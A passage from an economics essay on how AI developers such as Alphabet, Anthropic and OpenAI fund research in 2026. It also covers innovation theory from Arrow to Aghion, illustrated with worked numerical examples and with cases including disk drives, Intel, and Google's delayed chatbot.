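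These items don't explain the whole change, however, because free cash flow was already negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter. The fourth quarter is likely to be worse. Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its target for the year, which would leave a deficit of $21 billion to $31 billion if operating cash flow did not change.

Alphabet raised far more than it needed for the third quarter. It borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own shares. In June it had announced an equity raise of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

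Gerut also reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure is likely to rise to about $300 billion in 2027. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, its operating cash flow would be about $170 billion a year, so it would need about $130 billion from other sources. Growth in cloud computing should narrow that gap, but operating cash flow would have to rise by more than 75% to close it.

Alphabet has also committed to $1.08 trillion in future payments, some due after 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). This includes $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that have not yet begun. The total equals about six years of operating cash flow at the latest annual rate. Some of it is for energy and for equipment that Alphabet intends to sell, so not all of it is an investment in its own AI models.

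### How investors reacted

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent the day after it published these results, their worst day ever. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the fall erased about $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares dropped by roughly 7 per cent in trading after its results, while Microsoft's rose by about 4 per cent.

Alphabet had disappointed investors with its search revenue as well as its negative free cash flow. Revenue from Google Search grew by 12 per cent, below the 15 per cent analysts had expected and the 19 per cent recorded in the first quarter. David Wagner, a portfolio manager whom Gerut quotes, pointed to fears that AI was taking business away from search. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, thought investors were reacting to the use of shareholders' money to pay for AI. It is impossible to tell from one day's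 fall in the share price which concern mattered more.

Wagner's concern is the more serious one for Alphabet's ability to fund long-term research. Alphabet can build more slowly if financing is the only problem, but if AI is eroding the search business, it may be losing the profits that were supposed to pay for its research.

A record fall in Alphabet's share price did little to limit its access to funding. Chittum's figures imply that the company was still worth well over $3 trillion afterwards, so it could raise another $100 billion by issuing about 3 per cent more shares. Debt is also affordable for now. At an assumed interest rate of 5 per cent, the notes Alphabet sold in the third quarter would cost about $1.4 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its operating cash flow.

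### Anthropic's accounts and share sale

Anthropic had no older business to draw on, so it relied much more on investors. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the filing, which contained the first detailed public account of the company's finances.

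In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses of any company, but its operating loss was $693 million.

An accounting charge of $72.4 billion on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, makes up most of the difference. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion on notes that convert into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value. The notes are worth about $3 billion, so the company records a loss of $2 billion, although it has not paid anyone. The charge is a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own less of the company, but it does not reduce the money available for research.

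Anthropic's operations generated cash for the first time during those six months, bringing in $3.9 billion after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The company made a profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations.

An amended filing in November added the third quarter. According to a CNBC article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion and the net loss was $104 billion, again mostly because of changes in the value of notes and similar liabilities. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter, when quarterly growth had been 144 per cent.

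The Register puts Anthropic's agreements to pay for computing capacity at nearly a trillion dollars. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would take almost fifteen years to add up to that amount, and the company has other costs. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and Anthropic warned in the filing that it might not.

Anthropic raised a large reserve while investors were enthusiastic. In May 2026 it announced a private funding round of $65 billion, which valued it at $965 billion. In its public offering in November, it sold shares at $83 each and received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. The two November sales brought in about thirty times as much as its operations had in the first half of the year.

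Such a reserve could help Anthropic keep its research steady, as cash did for the young high-tech firms that Brown and Petersen studied. The $118 billion from November equals about 21 months of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. That would cover a bad year or two, but only about an eighth of its computing commitments.

### OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have to rely largely on leaks and executives' remarks to assess its finances. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, expects a prospectus in 2027. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in annualized revenue he expected the company to exceed by the end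 of 2025.

OpenAI's revenue has since grown, apparently at an increasing pace. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in August 2026 that the company now earned more from businesses than from consumers. In October it reported that 100,000 advertisers had signed up to advertise in ChatGPT. If advertising became a large business, OpenAI would have a source of income like those that pay for AI at Google and Meta. But it has also cut its prices to attract software developers, and Anthropic has responded with discounts. Lower prices may bring in more customers but reduce the revenue from each.

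SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2026 and then sold shares to the public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. xAI can therefore draw on SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet, and on the money SpaceX raises from investors. Its position is somewhat like DeepMind's inside Google, except that SpaceX's other businesses also need heavy investment, so xAI has to compete with them for money.

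Chinese developers work with smaller sums. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models, while Moonshot has raised money from venture capitalists and larger technology companies, including Alibaba. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba can use profits from its retail and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (roughly $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about as much as Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026.

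### What outside money changes

A company that funds research from its own profits can usually slow its investment when those profits fall. Long contracts for computing capacity remove much of that freedom. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and spends 60 on computing under fixed contracts, 25 on researchers and 10 on everything else, leaving 5. If revenue falls to 80, only 20 remains for researchers and everything else, so it must cut these costs by 43 per cent to avoid a loss. If it rented half of its computing by the month and could reduce that half in line with revenue, it would need to cut the other costs by only 26 per cent.

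These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a contract that secures chips for research can make researchers' jobs less secure. When sales are weak, though, chips that would have served customers become available for experiments. A developer in trouble might therefore have plenty of computing capacity for long research projects but too little money to pay the people who would use it.

Dependence on investors also makes the timing of a funding round more important. If a developer worth $965 billion sells $118 billion of new shares, the buyers get about 11 per cent of the company. If investors value it at only a third as much, they get about 27 per cent for the same money. In a severe downturn, they might not buy at all. A large firm with a profitable older business could more easily wait for prices to recover.

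Founders can protect themselves from shareholders by keeping most of the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders will retain 50.1 per cent of the voting power on shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, will appoint a majority of the board. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its for-profit company. Xinhua reported that Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use to pay for investment, acquisitions and staff without changing its present voting structure.

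Such voting control makes it much harder for impatient shareholders to end a research programme by replacing the managers. It also weakens the discipline that Jensen wanted investors to impose on managers with money to spare. But a company that must raise money every year still has to persuade investors to buy new shares or lend to it. Voting control therefore protects research best at a company that already has enough cash to continue.

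### How solid are the orders?

The best argument for the spending is that customers are already paying for the results. Third-quarter revenue rose 39 per cent from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, 48 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 per cent at Google Cloud. These businesses are also profitable. AWS had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, and Google Cloud kept 36 per cent of its revenue as operating profit. However, part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling TPU systems, which may not bring in recurring revenue as rented capacity does.

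Companies have also signed contracts for future years. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, about three times its current annual revenue, and Microsoft has one of $677 billion, which includes ordinary business software as well as AI. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. When analysts asked about the cost, he said Amazon could fund the plan.

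If Jassy is right, negative free cash flow is to be expected. A company pays for a data centre before it opens and earns the money back over many years, so a cloud business that doubles its investment will spend more cash than it takes in, even if every data centre eventually makes a profit.

Meta has less evidence of this kind because it mainly uses its data centres for its own products. It earns a return on AI mostly by making its advertising more effective, and its advertising revenue rose by 26 per cent. Its newer Muse models are still expensive to run. Meta expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it says would make them profitable once their revenue grows.

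The cloud backlogs are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the largest customers are AI developers that depend on investors. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its backlog, which was then $625 billion. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $1 trillion also appear as future sales in its suppliers' accounts. If investors lost confidence in AI, these developers could find it harder to pay just as the giants' own share prices were falling. The orders are real contracts, but they would offer the least protection in such a downturn.

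Demand for AI does not guarantee that its developers will be profitable. Jonathan Tower, a venture capitalist whom Forlini interviewed, thinks AI could bring "some of the most spectacular investment losses of our generation" even if it proves to be the most important invention in living memory. People kept using railways and fibre-optic networks after many of the investors who paid for them had lost their money.

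The annual cost of AI infrastructure also depends heavily on how long the chips last. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, or roughly $33 billion. Alphabet generally expects to use this equipment for six years, which means $5.6 billion of depreciation a year. If better chips made it obsolete after three years, the annual cost would be $11.1 billion. For a full year of purchases at the same rate, the difference would be about $22 billion a year.

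Chips should keep their value much longer than the models that run on them, since a developer can use the same chips to run its next model. Older chips also stay useful as long as demand exceeds supply. If supply caught up, owners of older chips would compete with owners of newer chips that do more work per unit of electricity, and could face lower prices and higher depreciation at the same time.

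The credit rating agency S&P expects the strain to last several years. In a forecast that 王 cites, it projected negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as a group, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft's cash flow was positive in the third quarter, so not every company in the group will be short of cash throughout. Even so, a ten-year research programme that began in 2026 could compete for funding in its first three years with data centres the company had already committed to pay for.

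## Why a secure monopolist gains little from innovating and a threatened one gains much

A company that can pay for ten years of research still has to decide whether the results would make it better off. Arrow argued that a monopolist safe from competition gains less from an invention than an inventor could earn from it in a competitive industry. An example with hypothetical numbers shows why, and how the monopolist's gain changes when it is no longer safe.

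### The replacement effect in numbers

Suppose the demand for a product is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the number of units sold in a year and P is the price at which buyers will take that many. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut this to 40. All the gains below are yearly and leave out the cost of the research.

With a unit cost of c, a monopolist earns the most by selling (100 − c)/2 units, and its profit is the square of that number. At a cost of 60 it sells 20 units at a price of 80 and earns 400. At a cost of 40 it sells 30 units at a price of 70 and earns 900. The invention is therefore worth 500 to it.

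Now suppose many competing firms make the product at a cost of 60. Competition keeps the price at 60, so together they sell 40 units and earn no profit. An inventor with a patent can charge them a royalty of up to 20 on each unit, the full amount the invention saves them. At that royalty, the inventor collects 20 × 40, or 800.

The monopolist gains less partly because it was holding back output to keep its price high. The lower cost saves it 20 on each of the 20 units it already sold, or 400 in total. The monopolist can also profitably sell ten more units, but they add only 100 because it has to cut its price to sell them. Jean Tirole later named this weaker incentive the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit of 900 replaces the 400 it already had.

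Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called an invention drastic if the old technology no longer limits what the inventor can charge. In the example, an invention is drastic if it brings the cost below 20. At a cost of 10, the most profitable price is 55, which nobody using the old process can match. Whoever controls the invention then earns 2,025.

| New unit cost | Gain to a secure monopolist | Gain to an inventor in a competitive industry | Ratio |
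|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 1.98 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.25 |

As the invention gets larger, the difference between the two gains grows until it equals the monopolist's old profit of 400, while the ratio of the larger gain to the smaller falls. Arrow proved that both patterns hold generally under his assumptions. The replacement effect therefore discourages small improvements proportionally more than large ones. This conflicts with the popular picture of dominant firms that keep improving their products in small ways but miss the major inventions.

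Even the inventor in the competitive industry receives less than the invention could be worth to society. If the product sold at its new cost of 40, buyers would gain 1,000 a year, while the inventor earns 800, or four fifths of that. For the drastic invention, buyers would gain 3,250, while the inventor earns 2,025, or about 62 per cent. Arrow tentatively concluded that private industry is biased against major inventions.

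Arrow's result depends on his definition of monopoly. He assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he classed a temporary monopoly as closer to competition if newcomers could enter with their own innovations. Schumpeter's businessman, who is alone in his field but fears the next new technology, is hardly a monopolist by that definition. Arrow also assumed that the inventor could collect royalties. If competing firms could copy the invention without paying, the inventor would lose the 800, while the monopolist would still gain 500. Arrow accepted this as the only reason to think that monopoly might encourage invention.

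In *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, Michael Whinston (2012) attributes the apparent conflict between Arrow and Schumpeter to the timing of competition. Arrow was concerned with competition before an innovation, which reduces the profit from not innovating, and Schumpeter with competition afterwards, which reduces the reward for innovating.

### When a rival could get the invention instead

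Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer if either could get the patent. In that case, the monopolist can no longer count on earning 400 if it does nothing. Gilbert compares their model to an auction because the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win.

The monopolist's loss depends on how the two firms would compete. If they compete on price, a newcomer with a cost of 40 charges just under 60, sells about 40 units and earns 800, while the monopolist sells nothing. Winning the patent is therefore worth the full 900 to the monopolist and 800 to the newcomer.

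Competition is less intense if each firm chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. The newcomer then produces about 26.7 units and the monopolist 6.7, at a price of about 66.7. The newcomer earns 711 and the monopolist 44, so the patent is worth 711 to the newcomer and 856 to the monopolist.

| Value of the invention to | Cost falls to 40 | Cost falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
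| A secure monopolist | 500 | 1,625 |
| A threatened monopolist, price competition | 900 | 2,025 |
| Its rival, price competition | 800 | 2,025 |
| A threatened monopolist, quantity competition | 856 | 2,025 |
| Its rival, quantity competition | 711 | 2,025 |

The monopolist will pay more than its rival for the smaller invention because a single seller can earn more than two competing ones. The drastic invention is worth the same to both firms, since whichever one gets it will have the market to itself.

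The threat nearly doubles the value of the smaller invention to the monopolist, from 500 to 900, even though the invention and the market are the same. This supports the claim that fear keeps a dominant firm innovating. However, buyers pay more if the monopolist wins the patent, 70 rather than the roughly 60 or 67 they would pay if the newcomer won it.

Pre-emption works only if the patent keeps everyone else out of the market. Suppose a newcomer could enter with any of four equally good inventions, each costing the equivalent of 300 a year to develop. The monopolist would have to spend 1,200 a year to control all four, more than protecting its monopoly is worth, while the newcomer would need only one. Language models seem closer to this case, because no single patent covers them and several companies have built frontier models.

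Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the winner could not sell the patent. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that if the winner can sell it, the more efficient researcher wins the race. Under quantity competition, a newcomer with the patent would sell it for anything above 711, and the monopolist would pay up to 856, so the monopoly survives but the newcomer does the research. A monopolist can also pre-empt a newcomer by buying the whole company.

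### Inventions bought and left unused

A threatened monopolist may even pay for an invention that is worse than what it already has. Suppose production with the new process costs 65 a unit, but the process would let a newcomer enter the market without the monopolist's patented process. Under quantity competition, the newcomer would earn 100 and the monopolist's profit would fall from 400 to 225. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 175 for the new process, outbidding the newcomer, even though it would never use it.

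Its research spending and patent count would both rise, but customers would get nothing, which is one reason to be careful with these measures of innovation. Fewer than half of AT&T's patents were in use in 1934, which is consistent with this kind of blocking. But companies also patent many things that prove useless, so the number of unused patents does not measure how much blocking goes on.

### When research is a gamble

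Research spending raises a firm's chance of winning the race to invent but doesn't guarantee it, and Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model reflects this uncertainty. Gilbert reports that she found a monopolist invests less than its challenger when the invention is drastic.

The reason is that a monopolist still earns its old profit while the race continues. Let π be what a firm earns each year during the race, W the value of winning, L the value of losing and r the interest rate. Let h be the rate at which the firm's own research succeeds and k the rate for its rival. Leaving out research costs, which are the same for both firms, the value of being in the race is

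V = (π + hW + kL) / (r + h + k)

A success today is worth W − V, because the firm gains the prize, W, but gives up its place in the race, V. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and each firm succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that either would take five years on average if it worked alone. The winner of the drastic invention earns 2,025 a year for ever, which is worth 2,025 / 0.1, or 20,250. During the race the monopolist earns 400 a year and the challenger earns nothing.

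| Value of a success today | Monopolist | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls to 10 | 11,350 | 12,150 |
| Cost falls to 40, price competition | 4,600 | 4,800 |
| Cost falls to 40, quantity competition | 4,422 | 4,267 |

The challenger has more to gain from speeding up its research on the drastic invention. It also has slightly more to gain on the smaller invention under price competition, although the monopolist would have won an auction for the same patent. Under quantity competition, the monopolist has more to gain. Gilbert notes that it is easy to construct examples with smaller inventions in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

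The threat matters a great deal in this version too. Inventing the drastic process today would be worth 5,417 to the monopolist if the challenger had no chance of success, and 16,827 if the challenger's success rate were 1 a year. In the second case, the monopolist would expect to lose its 400 soon anyway, so it would give up little by replacing it.

In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) concluded that "one need worry far less about persistent monopoly" than Gilbert and Newbery had suggested. In her model, however, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, not on its experience. A dominant firm with years of accumulated research may succeed more often for the same money. It might also spend less and rely on what it already knows, as happens in some of the later models Gilbert surveys.

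### New products and the trouble of switching

Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product, because a monopolist can keep selling the old product alongside it. Suppose ten customers would pay 100 for the old product and 20 for the new one, while ten others would pay 100 for the new and 20 for the old. Neither product costs anything to make. A monopolist with only the old product earns 1,000 by charging 100. With both at 100 it earns 2,000, so it gains 1,000 from the invention.

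If competing firms gave the old product away, an inventor could charge only 80 for the new one, because at a higher price the ten customers who prefer it would be better off with the free alternative. The inventor would gain 800, less than the monopolist. *Product Innovation Incentives* reaches the same ranking in a formal model where customers differ in which product suits them. In that model, the monopolist always has a stronger incentive to innovate than an inventor facing perfect competition. However, its incentive is stronger than that of an inventor facing a single seller of the old product only if the new product is of higher quality.

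According to Gilbert, Arrow's ranking holds again when the new product makes the old one obsolete. A dominant firm should therefore have more incentive to develop a product for different customers, or for the same customers to use for different purposes, than one that does the old job better.

Installing a new technology can also disrupt a firm's business. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008) point out in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* that lost sales cost a monopolist more because it earns more on each. Suppose an invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 59 but stops production for a tenth of a year. The monopolist loses two sales with a margin of 20 each, for a total of 40, or about two years' gain from the invention. Firms in a competitive industry lose nothing, because they were earning no margin.

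Critics of Arrow had built models in which more competition reduces innovation. Holmes and his colleagues find that when such disruptions are added to standard models, competition again encourages firms to adopt new technology. They also think disruptions help explain the growing evidence that firms facing more competition adopt more new technology.

### Why disk-drive makers were slow

In practice, the replacement effect and pre-emption usually operate together, so it is hard to tell how strong each one is. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated each effect separately for makers of hard disks between 1981 and 1998. Desktop computers used drives with 5.25-inch disks in the 1980s and moved to 3.5-inch ones in the 1990s. Established makers were slower than newcomers to offer the smaller drives, and companies that made only the larger ones had disappeared by the end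 of the century.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011), an earlier draft, describes the method. Igami took industry-wide records from annual trade reports and first estimated how readily buyers substituted one kind of drive for the other. That indicates how much a maker's new drives would take from sales of its old ones, which economists call cannibalisation. He then calculated the profits that any given number of competitors would have earned, and estimated the adoption costs that best explained when firms adopted the new drive, entered the industry or left it.

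He used this model to simulate the industry without cannibalisation, in which a maker's new drives take sales from its old ones. To do this, he split each established maker into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. Cannibalisation explained at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between the established makers and the newcomers.

In early simulations for the study, the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drive exceeded the share of established makers by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The gap narrowed to 5.3 points when the model left out cannibalisation and widened to 16.5 when it left out pre-emption. Fear of competition thus made established firms adopt sooner than they otherwise would have, but still later than newcomers. An established maker's yearly chance of adopting peaked at 37 per cent as the market took off around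 1988, then fell to about 1 per cent, because a late adopter would have been roughly the thirteenth company selling the new drives.

Igami found that established makers had lower overall costs of adopting the new drive, which counts against the common view that clumsiness made them slow. But the newcomers' costs include the expense of entering the industry, most of which they could have recovered by selling up. If that expense is excluded, the newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself. The percentages also depend on the model and come from a single change of technology, so they don't measure how much cannibalisation slows dominant firms in general.

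### Intel's competition with its own old chips

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the personal computer processor industry, where competition seems to have slowed innovation slightly. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 per cent of these processors. The study uses quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, sales, research spending and processor speed, which measures innovation more directly than patents do. In its model, both companies choose prices and research spending each quarter while computer owners decide whether to upgrade.

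The authors then simulated a market in which AMD had never existed. Intel alone spent about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, roughly double the $0.8 billion that the two companies spent together in the simulated duopoly, but processor quality improved only 4.2 per cent faster. Prices were 50 per cent higher, and consumers were worse off by $12 billion a year.

Even without AMD, Intel would have kept innovating because processors last. In 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, and an owner whose computer still works has little reason to buy another unless it is clearly better. If Intel had stopped improving its processors, it would soon have sold few except to first-time buyers. It would have been a monopolist, but not a secure one in Arrow's sense, because its profit would have fallen without innovation. It could also have charged more for each improvement than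 it could while competing with AMD.

The result reverses under other conditions. If enough new buyers had entered the market, a monopolist would have depended less on upgrades and innovated less than the two competitors. Competition also produces more innovation in the model when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. The AMD-Intel duopoly also innovated more than the monopoly when companies in the model set prices without considering future upgrades.

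Most AI companies do not sell anything that lasts in this way. Customers pay for Claude or ChatGPT by the month or by usage, and they keep nothing if they stop paying. If one company had the whole market, it could keep charging for the same model without having to persuade owners of an older one to upgrade. Open-weight models are different because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. Like Intel's old chips, they could limit what any developer can charge without improving its models, even if nobody released another open model.

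### When the old business runs the new one

A dominant firm entering a new market can run into problems that fear of losing sales does not explain. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines IBM's response to the personal computer in the 1980s and Microsoft's response to the internet in the 1990s. Both companies recognised the new market fairly quickly, had the necessary skills and invested heavily. IBM set up a separate division that built a $4 billion business and would have been the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent. Microsoft created an engineering group that grew to more than 4,000 people.

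Both companies later put the new unit back under the old organisation. IBM's personal-computer division made strategic mistakes that the authors blame on conflicts with the mainframe divisions, and IBM lost its power to set standards in the new market. Microsoft won the largest share of the browser market but gave up other chances to build profitable businesses on the internet.

The authors trace these conflicts to assets that the old and new businesses had to share, such as the company's reputation. Corporate customers paid IBM for reliability and support, whereas buyers of personal computers wanted new machines quickly and cheaply. Even a separate division sells under the company's name, so a poor product could damage the old business, and the strict testing that protected the old business could slow the new one. The managers of each business therefore have good reason to fight over how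 the company uses its name.

This problem can arise even if the new product takes no sales from the old one. Having to share assets hurt IBM before the personal computer seriously competed with its larger machines. Neither company was badly managed, in the authors' view, and both continued to do very well in their old markets. But two cases chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often shared assets hold a new business back. Many companies gain from them, as Xerox did when its copier sales force sold laser printers.

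### Google before ChatGPT

Google in 2022 looked much like Arrow's secure monopolist. In August 2024, the US judge Amit Mehta found that it had handled about 90 per cent of the country's general web searches and had maintained its monopoly illegally. He cited an internal study from 2020 which suggested that Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. If so, that revenue was hardly contestable in Shapiro's sense.

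Google secured some of that protection through contracts, paying $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine. Whinston describes a model he built with Ilya Segal in which letting established firms use exclusive contracts generally lowers the rate of innovation, even though the prospect of later using such contracts themselves might encourage newcomers.

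Google had the technology for a chatbot well before it offered one to the public. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017. The company described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but made neither generally available. Two of the main researchers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company, reportedly frustrated by the lack of a release. Over the same period, Google used language models to help interpret search queries.

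OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. By May 2024 it was placing AI-written answers above ordinary search results for users across the United States.

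Microsoft moved at least as fast, adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Bing had only a few per cent of the world's searches, so Microsoft had little search business of its own to replace. It told investors that each percentage point of market share it gained in search advertising would be worth $2 billion in revenue.

### Was Google protecting its advertising?

The replacement effect is a simple explanation for the delay. Google earns money when people look through a page of results and click on advertisements. A chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for advertisements and less reason to click. Suppose search earns 100, and a chatbot would earn 10 but reduce search profits to 85. Google would lose 5 by releasing it. Now suppose other companies' chatbots will cut search profits to 80 whatever Google does, and Google's own chatbot could still earn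 8. Google would then gain 8 by releasing it.

Google's executives gave a different reason. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said Google had to be more cautious than a small startup because people rely on its answers, so mistakes would hurt it more. The worry was reasonable. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints about false answers. When Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google's reputation for reliable answers was the kind of shared asset that Bresnahan and his colleagues describe, and the need to protect it could have delayed a chatbot even if no advertising revenue had been at risk.

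Cost was another obstacle. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Many chatbot answers would have been a more expensive way for Google to serve people who already used its search engine, while every user brought OpenAI attention or revenue it had not had before. The high cost therefore discouraged Google more than it discouraged OpenAI, for much the same reason that the replacement effect did.

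The speed of Google's response helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Language models did not become much cheaper or more accurate in the four months between ChatGPT's release and Bard's, so neither cost nor errors had made a release impossible. But the profit Google could expect if it did nothing had fallen. ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would accept a chatbot that made mistakes, which reduced the risk to Google's reputation. And Google may not have known how popular a chatbot would be, since even OpenAI's staff were surprised by ChatGPT's popularity.

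Cannibalisation probably contributed to the delay, but nobody has measured how much, as Igami did for disk drives. Concern for Google's reputation might have been enough to cause the delay on its own. Google's response is better evidence for the theory than the delay is, because soon after a competitor threatened its main business, Google released a product it had held back for years.

The feared loss of search revenue had not appeared in Google's totals by 2026. Revenue from search and closely related advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025. Google told investors in 2025 that searches with AI-written answers earned roughly as much as those without. According to Gerut's figures, search revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, though more slowly than in the first. The totals cannot show how much faster search revenue would have grown without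 chatbots, or how much Google would have lost by leaving them to OpenAI and Microsoft.

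## Rivalry among firms of nearly equal strength

Google had a search monopoly to protect when ChatGPT appeared, but it had no monopoly in AI models. By late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sold models of similar ability, and several other developers were only months behind. Theories about one monopolist and one newcomer do not describe this market well, because several established firms compete in it and each already earns money from its current model.

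Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, developed a theory of industries whose firms are nearly equal in strength with co-authors. Most earlier growth models had assumed that outsiders make every innovation. An outsider earns nothing before it innovates, so tougher competition can only reduce its reward. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2000), Aghion, Harris and colleagues instead assumed that each industry has two established firms that both do research. A firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead.

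In this model, competition has two opposing effects on the incentive to innovate. It lowers the profit that two equally advanced firms earn, so each has more to gain by getting ahead, which is called the escape-competition effect. But it also gives a laggard less to gain by catching up, because at first the laggard would earn only that same reduced profit.

### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and simpler firms than those in the published model. A firm that is one step ahead earns 10, and the laggard earns 0. If the two are level, each earns x. If they collude perfectly, they split the leader's profit and x is 5. If they sell identical products and undercut each other down to cost, x is 0.

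Suppose a firm's research effort, measured as the average number of steps it takes per unit of time, equals the immediate gain in profit from one step. A level firm's effort is then 10 − x and a laggard's is x. Laggards also copy the leader at a rate of 5, however much they spend on research. The leader does no research, because if it moved further ahead, the laggard would immediately learn its previous technology and remain one step behind.

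Let L be the share of time the firms spend level. Either firm can break the tie, so the industry leaves the level state at an average rate of 2(10 − x)L. It returns at a rate of (x + 5)(1 − L). Over a long period these rates must be equal, which gives

L = (x + 5) / (25 − x)

The industry's rate of advance is the sum of the two rates, or twice the first one:

4(10 − x)L = 4(10 − x)(x + 5) / (25 − x)

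| Profit of each level firm | Effort of each level firm | Laggard's effort plus copying | Share of time level | Industry's rate of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (collusion) | 5 | 10 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 43% | 10.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 25% | 9.0 |
| 0 (toughest competition) | 10 | 5 | 20% | 8.0 |

As competition gets tougher, the rate of advance rises and then falls, in an inverted U. A little competition helps because the firms are level about half the time and, when level, try harder to pull ahead. Under the toughest competition, level firms try hardest, but they are level only a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, further advance depends on a discouraged laggard catching up.

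Half of the steps in the table are catch-up steps, which produce no new technology, so the industry's best technology advances at half the rates shown. The curve has the same shape.

### What changes when firms look ahead

The published version of the inverted U comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*. Let a be the effort of each level firm, b the laggard's effort and h the copying rate. Their formula for the industry's rate of advance is

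4a(b + h) / (2a + b + h)

Putting in a = 10 − x, b = x and h = 5 gives the formula in the example. However, the firms in the paper do not simply respond to the immediate gain in profit. They also consider how long a lead will last. If π is the leader's profit, future profits are not discounted and the cost of research is half the square of effort, the paper's results can be written as

a = √(h² + 2(π − x)) − h

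b = √(h² + a² + 2π) − h − a

With π = 10 and h = 5, as in the example, these formulas produce no inverted U. The rate of advance rises all the way from 2.8 under collusion to 4.1 under the toughest competition. If the copying rate is 1 instead of 5, the inverted U returns but is shallow. The rate rises from 3.50 under collusion to a peak of 3.53, then falls to 3.41 under the toughest competition.

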